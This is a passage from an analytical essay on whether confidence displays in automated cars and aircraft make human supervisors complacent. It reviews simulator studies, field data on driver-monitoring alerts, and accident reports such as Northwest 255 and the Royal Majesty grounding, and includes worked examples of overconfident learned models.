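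Hopkins is the most direct test of whether a continuous display does more than a simple alarm. Thirty-six people with no experience of these driving aids each drove four times, twice without a display and twice with one. Seventeen of them had Helldin's seven-level reliability display, moved from the dashboard to the lower right of the simulated windscreen. The other 19 had a takeover request, a picture of hands on a wheel with a loud beep, six seconds before each failure. The reliability display also beeped at six seconds, but by then it had already fallen to level 5 at 26 seconds before the failure, level 4 at 20 and level 3 at 14.

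Hopkins counted how often drivers touched the tablet used for their secondary task in the last 30 seconds before a failure. When nothing on the road hinted at the failure, the reliability display cut the average from 12.8 touches to 7.7, and the takeover request cut it from 12.9 to 9.5. The two displays did not differ statistically. At intersections, where drivers had learned to expect trouble, neither display made a significant difference. Drivers with no display already touched the tablet 36% less before these failures than before ones they couldn't foresee, a drop similar to what the displays produced for those.

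People took over about two seconds sooner with the reliability display than with the takeover request. Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair, because every drop in the display was followed by a failure. The display group effectively had 26 seconds' warning and the other group had six, so the earlier takeovers are unsurprising. A real confidence display would sometimes drop and recover, and Tijerina's results suggest that some drivers would then wait before taking over.

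The touches also cover only the half-minute when the reading was already falling, so they provide little evidence about a driver who sees seven full boxes and then uses the tablet for ten minutes. Hopkins's participants wore eye trackers, but the comparison of the displays relies on tablet use, and people can stop tapping a tablet without looking at the road.

A confidence reading can also take up time when time is short. In *Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022), 49 people rode in a simulated car that was unsure what a pedestrian would do. The car displayed what it intended to do, and they could enter a decision to stop or drive through. They took longer to decide when the display included a confidence value, and longest when that value was low, which is when the car most needs a prompt answer. They also trusted the car less and found it less usable than a version with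 no value. They may have spent the extra time looking harder at the pedestrian, which would be a good use of it, or working out what the number meant, but decision times can't show which.

### Missing the signs in traffic

A driver who watches the road notices trouble before it becomes an emergency. If a truck in the next lane slows down and the car behind it closes up, that car will probably pull into the driver's lane. He, Kanaan and Donmez tested whether drivers still notice such cues when the car shows what it can handle (*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*). Their 48 participants used a Level 2 system. One group of sixteen had a display that showed only that the automation was on. A second group had a capability display with takeover requests, and a third had the same display with added information about surrounding traffic.

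The capability display showed up to four green bars across the road ahead. The car's speed control could brake at no more than 0.3 g, so its ability to cope depended on the distance to the vehicle in front. Four bars meant the car could cope even if that vehicle stopped dead, and three meant it could cope with braking of up to 0.8 g. The bars turned orange when the car was handling a braking vehicle, and red, with three beeps, when the driver had to step in. This confidence indicator is unusually clear because it gives the conditions under which the car will cope.

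Each participant faced eight traffic conflicts, four of which the car could handle alone. Drivers with the capability display never braked, accelerated or changed the speed setting ahead of a conflict in 128 attempts, though some moved a foot or hand into position. The odds of any such preparation or early action were 3.8 times as high for drivers with the plain display. Drivers with the capability display took longer to first look at the cues and spent a smaller share of their time looking at them. When cues appeared, drivers with the plain display looked less at the secondary task, but He and colleagues report no such drop for those with the capability display.

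This is the best evidence in driving that a display of the car's abilities can take attention from the road. Drivers with the capability display anticipated less than drivers with the plain one, but they still kept a longer gap to the other vehicle in the conflicts that the car could not handle alone, presumably because the beeps told them when to brake. Their gap was shorter only in the milder conflicts.

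He et al. suspect over-reliance, which may be right for a real car. But the simulator's takeover requests were completely reliable, so drivers who relied on the display for early warnings lost little. The result shows how people respond to a very good indicator. The same habits would be dangerous with an indicator that missed one failure in four, but the experiment did not include any misses.

It is also hard to blame the bars in particular, because the same group had both the bars and the takeover requests, and a dependable alarm alone might have been enough to make them stop looking for cues. The bars also lay on the road itself, so these drivers could watch them without looking down at the dashboard. They neglected the cues in favor of the secondary task. He (2020), in a doctoral thesis that covers this experiment, concludes that reliance on the automation may matter more for anticipation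 than how much drivers look at the cues. That fits the results for the group with added traffic information, who anticipated the most although they looked at the cues no more than the group with the plain display.

### Over a working week

Most of these drivers spent only an hour or two with their car, whereas owners have years. Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving* (2017), invited six people to make the same half-hour simulated commute on five consecutive days and to bring anything they wanted to do on the way. The car did not require them to watch the road. A "health-bar" on a tablet in the centre console showed the system's overall state in green, amber or red. On ordinary days it changed at random between green and amber, and nothing went wrong.

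Participants read articles, watched films, used social media and put on nail polish. Those who trusted the car most glanced at the health-bar less and focused on their own activities. On the fourth day heavy fog came down, the bar sank into the red, and the car gave the driver five seconds to take over. Two of the six, one reading and the other watching a film, had not noticed the bar falling and learned of the problem from the alarm. Another saw the amber bars run down and turn red, and put their hands on the wheel in readiness.

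These two drivers watched neither the road nor the confidence bar, whereas the usual worry is that drivers will watch the bar instead of the road. They had some justification for ignoring the bar, because people learn that amber is harmless when the bar drifts into it for no visible reason three days running. Six people are too few to show how common this is. Of the five who came back on the last day, two trusted the car much less than before the emergency. The other three trusted it more, because they took its handing back control as a sign of intelligence.

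A larger experiment at the same university, described by Large, Burnett and colleagues in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour* (2019), had 49 drivers commute for five days in a simulated Level 3 car. While the car was driving, they looked at the road about a third of the time on Monday and less than a fifth of the time by Friday. More than 80% used their phones. The RAC Foundation's *Drivers and conditionally-autonomous cars* (2019), a summary of the study by the charity that commissioned it, reports growing signs of complacency. As the week passed, people increasingly used the minute's notice before a planned handover to put their things away at leisure, and did less to get ready to drive.

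Some of these participants had a picture of the car's sensors that turned green, amber or red, with a soft tone at each change, while the rest saw only whether the car was in automatic or manual mode. The published percentages show that people look at the road less as they get used to a self-driving car. Because the percentages combine both groups, they can't show whether an indicator speeds up or slows down this decline. The video coding had categories for phones, books, laptops, tablets, sleeping, cosmetics and the road, but none for the sensor display.

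Large and colleagues tested the sensor display's effect in an emergency handover on the fourth day, when bad weather made the sensors fail and show red on the display. Drivers with the display took 2.1 seconds less to look at the road and get at least one hand on the wheel, but they checked their mirrors no more than the others did. Large and colleagues suggest that drivers with the display may have expected it to point out any obstacles, and so didn't look for any themselves. That is close to indicator complacency, but the evidence is thin, because drivers without the display checked just as little and the road was nearly empty.

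### Drivers who learn the timing

Field data on production cars show something similar with a different kind of signal. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. If the car's Autopilot detected no turning force on the wheel for a while, it displayed a grey picture of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the alerts became louder and redder, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

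*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and MIT. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 alerts, roughly one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and how quickly a nudge would silence the reminder. They also looked away from the road more and did more unrelated things around the alerts. A safety engineer who tracked only escalations would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

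About half the alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor, so not every alert was a sign of neglect. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The sample of 14 people, 12 of them men, is too small and too skewed for the percentages to serve as estimates for all Tesla owners.

This shows that drivers can learn the timing of a safety signal and use it to decide how long to look away, and that they do so within weeks on real roads. Someone whose confidence bar had always turned yellow five seconds before trouble might learn to keep looking away during those five seconds. But the reminders came whenever the driver's hands had been still for long enough, so drivers could rely on the timing they learned. A confidence bar depends on the road and can fail to fall before trouble, and a month of driving is too short to learn how often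 that happens. A Tesla driver who ignored the reminder for too long also lost the use of Autopilot, whereas a driver who ignores a yellow bar usually faces no penalty.

Drivers also get distracted in cars without a graded indicator. In a related IIHS study, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, the car's combined steering and speed control, for four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports higher odds of distraction or hands-free driving with the system than in manual driving during the second half of the month. According to IIHS, one of the three groups was distracted for more than 30% of the time with the system on. The S90 had only a green and grey steering-wheel symbol, so a graded confidence bar can't have caused the distraction.

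### How long drivers look at the indicator itself

Only one of these experiments gives a usable figure for how long drivers looked at the indicator. Kunze's drivers spent between 5% and 16% of their time looking at the heartbeat, depending on the fog and on how one reads the average. That much time matters at 70 mph, but the drivers looked more at both the heartbeat and the road in fog, so they were not watching the heartbeat in place of the road.

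Kraft, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) compared a display that showed only basic system status with a fuller one that had six indicators, including whether the car had recognised the vehicle ahead and the lane markings. Drivers preferred the fuller display but, by Hopkins's account, spent significantly more time monitoring it than the road. Six indicators take longer to read than one bar, so the result may be due more to clutter than to confidence. It does at least show that a display can draw a driver's attention away from the road.

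A driver who trusts a green bar doesn't need to stare at it. A half-second glance once a minute, less than 1% of the driver's time, is enough to confirm that it is still green. The driver can look at a phone for the rest of the minute. An experimenter who looks for people gazing at the bar will find few of them and may wrongly conclude that nobody depends on it. To detect indicator complacency, an experiment would need to measure how often drivers look at the road while the bar is green, compared with drivers who have no bar. None of these experiments reports that for a car that sometimes fails while the bar is green.

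## How an indicator can be silently wrong

A confidence indicator can read high during a failure because it has no power, depends on the same bad input as the automation, measures something other than what is going wrong, or uses a learned model that is overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. These faults look the same to the supervisor, but a remedy for one often does nothing for another. The best-documented examples come from accident reports. Most involve alarms rather than graded bars, but a silent alarm reassures people much as a green bar does.

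### When silence means no power

A take-off configuration warning sounds if the pilots push the throttles forward while the flaps or another control is in the wrong position. It checks the crew's work rather than an automated system's, so it is only loosely comparable to a confidence indicator. But it is silent both when the controls are set correctly and when the warning itself has failed.

The takeoff warning had no power and stayed silent when Northwest 255 took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. In *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC, Detroit Metropolitan Wayne County Airport* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to a loss of current at a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat, but could not determine why the current had stopped.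 One possibility was a thin insulating film on the contacts, which would have blocked the current while the breaker still looked closed.

The aircraft had a second indicator to show when the first had failed. The warning unit monitored about 80% of its own parts and lit a "fail" light on the overhead panel if one of them broke. It checked its power supplies by comparing the power coming in with the power going out. When no power came in, none went out, so the two matched and the light stayed off. Investigators confirmed this by opening the same breaker on a similar aircraft. The manufacturer's failure analysis wrongly stated that the light would come on. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the analysis, and one of its engineers testified that it would have done so even without this mistake, because pilots had other ways to check the flaps.

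A test earlier in the day would not have helped much, because the warning probably still had power about two hours before the crash. At that time, a pilot riding in the cockpit from Detroit to Saginaw, two flights before the crash, heard the word "flaps" when the captain added power to turn off the runway.

The NTSB found "no indication" that the crew forgot the flaps because they were relying on the warning. The cockpit recording showed that the pilots never ran the taxi checklist, whose first item was the flaps and slats. They had been dealing with a change of runway, a new weather broadcast and a missed turn, and they probably thought they had already finished the list.

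Investigators had asked about reliance because other Northwest pilots told them that some crews checked their settings by briefly advancing the throttles while taxiing. If no warning sounded, those crews assumed the aircraft was ready. A company check pilot recommended the practice. It was a sensible way to find a slightly wrong trim setting before reaching the runway, but if the warning system has failed, no alarm sounds whatever the settings are. To test the warning itself, a crew has to set something wrong on purpose, advance the throttles and listen for the alarm.

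The NTSB reasoned that the silence would have strengthened the pilots' belief that the flaps were out. This may have misled them later, when the aircraft struggled to climb. They probably thought they had met wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. There had been several warnings of it that evening.

In August 2008, another aircraft of the same type, Spanair 5022, took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted, and the crew got no warning. It stalled and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, approved its final report, *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, in 2011. The commission examined one relay three times but could not reliably establish why the warning had failed.

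This relay switches several systems according to whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. On the ground, it should turn on the take-off warning and turn off the heater in a probe that measures outside air temperature. In flight, it should do the reverse. Earlier that day, the crew had turned back from the runway because the probe's reading had risen as high as 104 °C, which happens when the heater runs on the ground. A relay stuck in its in-flight position would explain both the high reading and why the warning did not sound.

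If so, the warning was intact but switched off, as it is on every flight after take-off. The only visible symptom was a temperature reading that has no obvious connection with flaps. CIAIAC attributes the accident to a crew that did not set the flaps, missed the error at three later checks and then failed to recognise the stall. It lists the absent warning and poor crew coordination as contributing factors, but does not list reliance on the warning as a cause.

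Two such accidents don't establish a pattern of dependence, because they would occur even if crews didn't depend on the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews forget the flaps on one take-off in 100,000, and the warning is dead on one in 1,000. If these events are unrelated, both happen on one take-off in 100 million. If reliance on the warning made crews ten times as forgetful, such accidents would be ten times as common, but each would still leave the same evidence of retracted flaps and a dead alarm. To detect dependence, investigators need to know whether crews check less when they have the warning than when they don't, or at least how a particular crew used it.

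### Two positions from the same instruments

The alarm on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had power and worked as designed, but the ship still ran aground. In June 1995, on a voyage from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, it hit a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose within about an hour of departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method does not correct for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

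The autopilot had a safeguard against bad GPS data. It calculated its own dead-reckoned position, compared it with the receiver's, and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. While the receiver had satellite data, this was a useful comparison. Once the receiver lost the satellites, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so both contained the same error, *e*:

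(true position + *e*) − (true position + *e*) = 0

The error cancels when the two positions are compared, however large it grows. After more than 33 hours it was about 17 miles, and the difference between the positions was still close to zero. The autopilot also restarted its own estimate from each receiver position it accepted, so a slowly growing error would have been unlikely to produce a difference of 200 metres anyway.

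The receiver did signal that it had lost the satellites. It chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. It also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop transmitting, so they had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The receiver could also have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

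As a result, the main console kept showing the ship on its planned route. The NTSB noted in its recommendations after the accident that the console had switched to dead-reckoned positions with no perceivable change in its display.

The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a paper chart every hour, and the captain regularly came to the bridge to look at the chart and the radar map. But the plotted positions came from the same GPS receiver that supplied the map, so the chart and the map agreed and were both wrong. The ship also had an older radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The officers treated it as a backup, and the second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS.

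There were other signs. The second officer never saw a buoy that the ship should have passed, but he told the master he had seen it, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the correct lane cannot normally see, and later reported blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm could have warned the officers perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero metres, the setting used in port, instead of the usual three.

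In this case, the NTSB concluded that the officers had relied on the position alarm instead of monitoring the receiver, and it named overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause. It also compared their behaviour to primary-backup inversion.

The officers had some reason to trust the alarm. In earlier episodes of poor GPS reception, which they called "chopping", the position jumped about and the alarm usually went off, so they had learned to expect an alarm when GPS data was bad. But the data in those episodes was erratic, and the officers could not have learned from them what would happen when the data became smooth and wrong.

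The same report describes Northwest 255 as another case in which the crew "apparently relied" on a warning, which contradicts the Board's finding nine years earlier. The earlier finding deserves more weight because it came from the full investigation of that crash. The later remark is a brief comparison in a report about a ship, and it misidentifies the aircraft as a Boeing 737.

### A good score for the wrong thing

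The bar in the Iowa car showed confidence in lane keeping. Such a bar can be full, and correct, while the car is heading for a stopped lorry, because the lane lines are clear and the car is following them.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 came close to this kind of failure. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system with a hands-free mode. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both. In San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E travelling at nearly 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E, doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

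The car stays in hands-free mode only while it is centred in its lane on a mapped motorway of an approved kind, the markings on both sides of the lane are visible, and the driver is facing the road. None of these conditions depends on whether something is standing in the lane. An icon on the instrument panel shows that the mode is on. Drivers may read it as a measure of confidence, as they may with any "engaged" light, although Ford does not present it as one.

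Ford designed the car's cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford did this because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and braking suddenly for a false alarm endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, has no such speed limit, but it brakes only when the camera and radar together give it high confidence that there is a hazard. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. Drivers could also use hands-free mode with emergency braking switched off.

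At 75 mph, the icon's miss rate for a stopped vehicle ahead must therefore be close to 100%, however well the car keeps its lane. Even a careful owner would have had trouble finding this out, because the manual stated that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not specifically mention that above 65 mph the car would not slow for stationary vehicles.

The driver-monitoring system had a similar weakness. It alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly and receive no alert. The camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It measured where the driver's face and eyes were pointing, which is easier to measure than attention. The system was not designed to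 detect impairment, and the Philadelphia driver had been drinking.

The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the hands-free system. The navigation screen probably distracted the San Antonio driver, and a phone probably distracted the Philadelphia driver, whose crash also involved alcohol and speeding. The stated causes do not single out the icon, and the drivers might have looked away just as much without it. In each crash, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. That could have alerted a driver who was watching the road, but it would not have changed the icon.

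### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Many driving systems interpret camera images with a learned model, a program that engineers train on many examples until its answers are usually right. The model often gives a confidence figure with each answer. That figure can be accurate for images like the training examples but far too high for others.

A toy model shows why. Suppose it has to decide whether a bright stripe in the image is a lane line. It measures the stripe's contrast with the road, *c*, and turns it into a score, *s*:

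*s* = 4*c* − 2

It then converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 100% with a standard formula:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

In the training images, the contrast *c* ranged from 0 to 1. A stripe with a contrast of 0 gets a score of −2 and a confidence of 12%. At 0.5 the confidence is 50%, and at 1 it is 88%. We assume these figures are right for the training images, so 88% of the stripes with a contrast of 1 are lane lines.

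Now the car drives on a wet road at night, and its headlights reflect off a long strip of tar used to repair a crack. The contrast is 2, higher than in any training image. The score is 6, and the confidence is 99.75%, which is higher than it ever was for a real lane line.

Nothing in the model has broken. Training adjusted the numbers 4 and −2 to fit contrasts between 0 and 1. Beyond that range, the formula continues in the same direction because training included no examples there to correct it. The model also has to divide 100% between "lane line" and "not a lane line", with no option for "unlike anything in training". A real network has millions of adjustable numbers, so its behaviour on strange images is harder to predict, but many networks end with a similar conversion from score to confidence. Unfamiliar images do not always raise the confidence. Snow that hides the lines might lower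 the contrast, and the confidence would then fall, as it should.

Engineers can check calibration on images kept out of training and correct it if confidence is generally too high. One common correction divides every score by the same number. Dividing by 2 lowers the confidence for the best training stripe from 88% to 73%, and for the tar from 99.75% to 95%. The tar still gets the highest confidence, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If the held-out images came from the same dry roads as the training set, the check would not reveal a problem with wet ones.

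Training several models and comparing their answers can help, because models that give the same answer on ordinary images may give different answers on strange ones. But if all of them were trained on the same dry roads, they may all mistake the tar for a lane line, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error, just as comparing the *Royal Majesty*'s two positions did not.

### What a good average hides

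A manufacturer could publish an accurate miss rate for such an indicator and still mislead drivers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the indicator never gives a false alarm in 1,000,000 trips. The automation fails on 0.05% of the 999,000 trips in conditions familiar to the model, and the indicator misses 2% of those failures. The automation fails on 6% of the other 1,000 trips, where conditions are unfamiliar, and the indicator misses 80% of those failures.

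| | Familiar trips | Unfamiliar trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 499.5 | 60 | 559.5 |
| Failures under a high reading | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Indicator miss rate | 2% | 80% | 10% |
| Trips with a high reading | 998,510 | 988 | 999,498 |
| Chance of failure given a high reading | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 17,000 |

The overall miss rate is about 10%, the same as for the better indicator in the earlier benchmark. But about 83% of the misses (48 of 58) occur in one trip in a thousand.

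On a familiar trip, a high reading is excellent evidence because it means the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 2,000. On an unfamiliar trip, the bar looks just as full, but the chance falls only from 1 in 17 to 1 in 21, so the driver learns almost nothing from the reading.

Testing on ordinary trips would probably not reveal the problem. In a random sample of 10,000 trips, the manufacturer could expect about ten unfamiliar trips and fewer than six failures of any kind. More likely than not, the sample would contain no false high readings. A driver who makes two trips a day would see a false high reading about once every 24 years on average.

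The average also depends on where people drive. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the same car in a region where 1% of trips are unfamiliar instead of 0.1%. In a million trips there, 490 of the 1,095 failures would happen under a high reading, so the overall miss rate would be 45% instead of 10%, even though the car and the indicator are unchanged. Drivers there who relied on the published 10%, which was accurate in the first region, would trust the indicator far too much.

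It would make sense for drivers to watch the road mainly on unfamiliar trips. If a driver who watches the road catches 70% of failures, watching on the 1,000 unfamiliar trips would catch about 34 of the 58 missed failures, and watching on all 999,000 familiar trips would catch about seven more. Watching would therefore catch nearly 5,000 times as many missed failures per trip in unfamiliar conditions, although the advantage would be smaller if those conditions also made failures harder for people to see.

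But drivers would have to know which trips are unlike the model's training data. Heavy snow is an obvious example, but a shiny strip of tar on a road the driver uses every day is much less obvious. A driver who looks only at the bar will not notice the snow or the tar.

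## What people do when the indicator is silently wrong

In most driving experiments on confidence indicators, the indicator never shows high confidence while the car is failing. In the Iowa simulator, every driver who had a confidence bar experienced two failures during which it showed high confidence. Gaspar and colleagues randomly divided sixty drivers, aged 25 to 40, among three displays. One group saw only a steady green road icon while the automation was on. The second also saw a three-step confidence bar, and the third had the icon, the bar and a chime that sounded when the bar turned yellow. All the drivers first practised for about ten minutes and responded to two takeover requests, so they began the main drive expecting an alert whenever the automation failed.

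### Failures with a warning

When a takeover request came, drivers with a bar looked up from the trivia sooner than drivers with only the icon. The bar had given them a head start by turning yellow five seconds earlier. The bar alone did less to speed up the takeover. Drivers with the chime regained control significantly faster than either of the other groups, and Shull, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) also credit the combination of bar and chime in the journal version of the study, *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*. A driver reading a tablet can hear a chime without looking up at the bar.

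Few drivers took over because of a yellow bar. Across the 360 signalled failures, drivers regained control before the request 25 times. Even if the three groups were the same size and all 25 cases came from the two groups with a bar, drivers took over early in only about one in ten of the failures in which a bar turned yellow. Yellow was not an instruction to take over, though, and four other yellow readings in the same drive were not followed by a failure.

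Video showed whether each driver looked first at the road or at the instrument panel after a request. Drivers with a bar looked at the panel, which Gaspar and colleagues found encouraging, although they could not tell whether the display was useful to those drivers. Looking at the panel is also slightly worrying, because the car was already on the shoulder and the panel could add little to the alarm.

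In three of the six signalled failures, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before the request. Drivers looked up sooner in those three than when the tablet stayed on, but they took longer to regain control.

### Failures without a warning

In the two silent failures, the car drifted just as far as in the signalled ones. If the driver did not correct the drift within five seconds of the car reaching its furthest point, the simulator jerked the car back into its lane and the drive continued. Gaspar and colleagues report that the sixty drivers responded correctly and in time in only 2 of the 120 silent failures, both with the same driver.

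In 63 of the 120 cases, people looked up only after the jerk. Four drivers then took control, seven times in total, when the car was already back in its lane. That leaves about 55 cases in which the driver neither rescued the car nor looked up because of the jerk. Some of these drivers may have kept their eyes on the trivia throughout, while others may already have been looking up and let the car drift. The second group would be much more interesting, because they would have had the evidence in front of them and still not intervened. The published counts do not separate the two groups.

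The drivers in the icon group had no bar to over-trust, yet they did about as badly as possible, so the green bar alone does not explain the failures. Only one person in the whole experiment caught both silent failures, so at most one driver in the icon group did. The icon itself might have reassured them a little.

Gaspar and colleagues do not break down the silent failures by display, and a breakdown would reveal little anyway. Suppose that drivers with the icon catch 2% of silent failures and that the bar has the worst possible effect, reducing this to zero. With twenty drivers in each group and two failures per driver, the icon group would catch 0.8 failures on average. If we treat the failures as independent, the chance that the icon group would also catch none is:

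0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

So an experiment of this size would show no difference nearly half the time, even if the bar had eliminated all monitoring of the road. The effect would have been much easier to detect if the icon group had caught twenty of its forty failures and the bar group only ten.

Several features of the experiment probably kept performance this low. Drivers were told to play trivia and thought they had to earn the $15 bonus, though everyone received it. Nobody could crash. Drivers who noticed the first jerk also learned that the car would return to its lane without help, which would be dangerous to assume on a real road. Some participants finished a trivia question before responding to a takeover request, while an alarm was sounding, so we can't attribute much of their inattention to the green bar.

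The low catch rate suggests that drivers this absorbed in a secondary task were hardly looking at the road, so an indicator can't take much of their attention away from it. The Iowa bar gave some notice of six failures in eight, while drivers without any signal caught about one in sixty. Even an indicator that misses 25% of failures could therefore be a large improvement for these drivers. It is harder to say how an indicator affects a driver who would otherwise look up every few seconds, and the Iowa experiment had few such drivers, if any.

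A decisive experiment needs a comparison group without the bar, failures under a high reading, and a measure of attention to the road while the bar is green. The Iowa study had the first two but lacked the third. Its video analysis covered where drivers were looking when the request came, five seconds after the bar had turned yellow.

### What drivers thought they would have done

After the drive, Gaspar and colleagues asked participants how likely they would have been to take back control if the car had not alerted them to a failure. The average answer was 3.88 on a scale from 1 ("very likely") to 7 ("very unlikely"). They take this to mean that many drivers were at least moderately confident, and contrast it with the result that only one in sixty had twice taken back control without an alert.

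The contrast is real, but 3.88 is very close to the middle of the scale. That average could come from sixty people who were unsure, or from thirty who were sure they would notice and thirty who were sure they wouldn't. The question also set no time limit for noticing, so someone who pictured the car rolling along the shoulder for half a minute could reasonably expect to notice.

Still, these people had just been through two silent failures, and accurate answers would have been mostly 6s and 7s. Many may not have realised that the failures had happened. A driver who looked up after the jerk saw the car in the middle of its lane and, in two of the groups, a full green bar. That driver could easily have taken the jerk for clumsy steering rather than the end of a five-second emergency.

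### Pilots with wrong advice about ice

Pilots of iced-up aircraft have a harder checking task than drivers who can see the lane lines. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain that ice changes an aircraft's performance and control in ways that are hard to sense, and that the sensors then in use mostly detected the ice itself and not its effects. They proposed software, including neural networks trained on simulated flights, that would estimate from the aircraft's behaviour how badly the ice was affecting it.

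They also saw that such a system might mistake large atmospheric waves for ice. In these waves, which are 8 to 24 kilometres long, sinking air can slow an aircraft in much the same way as ice does. A pilot who noticed the loss of speed would also have trouble telling the two apart, so the pilot's own check would be weakest where the system was likely to be wrong.

An early simulator experiment tested pilots with a smart icing system that sometimes gave inaccurate information. Twenty-seven pilots flew twenty approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which showed how to respond. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was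 unfamiliar.

This is stronger evidence of harm than the Iowa result because the unaided pilots did well enough for the pilots with the faulty aid to do worse. But wrong advice about the ice misled these pilots, not a false reading of the aid's confidence. The comparison group also had no aid, so the experiment measures the harm from a bad aid and not the extra harm from a bad confidence reading. The experiment distinguishes status displays from commands, and a confidence bar is closer to a status display. A wrong confidence bar may therefore do less harm than a wrong command, since the supervisor still has to decide what to do.

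The effect of unfamiliar icing is worrying for confidence indicators in general. A pilot who knows how a certain kind of icing feels can compare the advice with that experience. Learned models are also least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, so the machine and its human backup may get worse together.

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. Suppose pilots handle 70% of icing encounters well without help, 85% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. If *p* is the share of advice that is correct, the aid breaks even when:

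0.85*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.70

This gives *p* = ⅔, so with these made-up figures, an aid that is right 60% of the time does more harm than good. A useful confidence indicator could change that by warning pilots to be sceptical of the bad advice, so that they handled more than 40% of those encounters well. A false high reading would remove this protection and might make the wrong advice more persuasive.

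McGuirl and Sarter compared two groups of pilots using an icing aid, across 420 approaches in each group. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

Pilots with the confidence display more often reversed a first response that was not working, which may be the most relevant result for complacency. They would normally have to notice that the aircraft was not recovering to do this, which suggests that the display had not replaced attention to the aircraft. But a falling confidence reading could also have prompted the reversals. Eye tracking could help to decide between these explanations.

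Stalls could also have increased in any approaches where the aid was confident and wrong, even though the total was lower. A test of indicator complacency would need to count the stalls in those approaches separately and compare them with stalls in the same approaches flown without the display.

### A number that is right on average

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) comes closer to that comparison, although its 41 participants were students looking at simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second. Participants then saw a bar showing the detection aid's confidence (75%, 50% or 25%) that the image contained a target, and decided whether there had been one. In some trials they had no aid.

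The aid was well calibrated, because 75% of the images with a 75% reading contained a target, and the other two readings also matched the actual rates. In trials without the aid, half the images had a target. The table shows how often participants reported a target when there was none.

| Images | No aid | 25% reading | 50% reading | 75% reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36% | 26% | 40% | 63% |
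| Poor | 57% | 41% | 58% | 81% |

With clear images, a 75% reading on an image without a target raised false alarms from 36% to 63%. I would not count this as over-trust, though it looks similar and Spain and Bliss say it resembles automation bias.

Each participant saw 24 clear images with a 75% reading, of which 18 had a target and six did not. Participants reported a target 18.4 times on average. About 3.8 of these reports were false alarms (63% of six), so about 14.6 were correct. They also correctly judged 2.2 images to be empty, for a total of 16.8 right answers out of 24.

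Someone who always answered "target" at a 75% reading would have been right 18 times and wrong on every image without a target. So participants could have scored higher by following the aid more closely, though they would have looked more gullible whenever it was wrong. A high error rate under a false high reading therefore does not prove over-trust. This conclusion could change if false alarms were much worse than misses, as they might be if somebody fired at the target.

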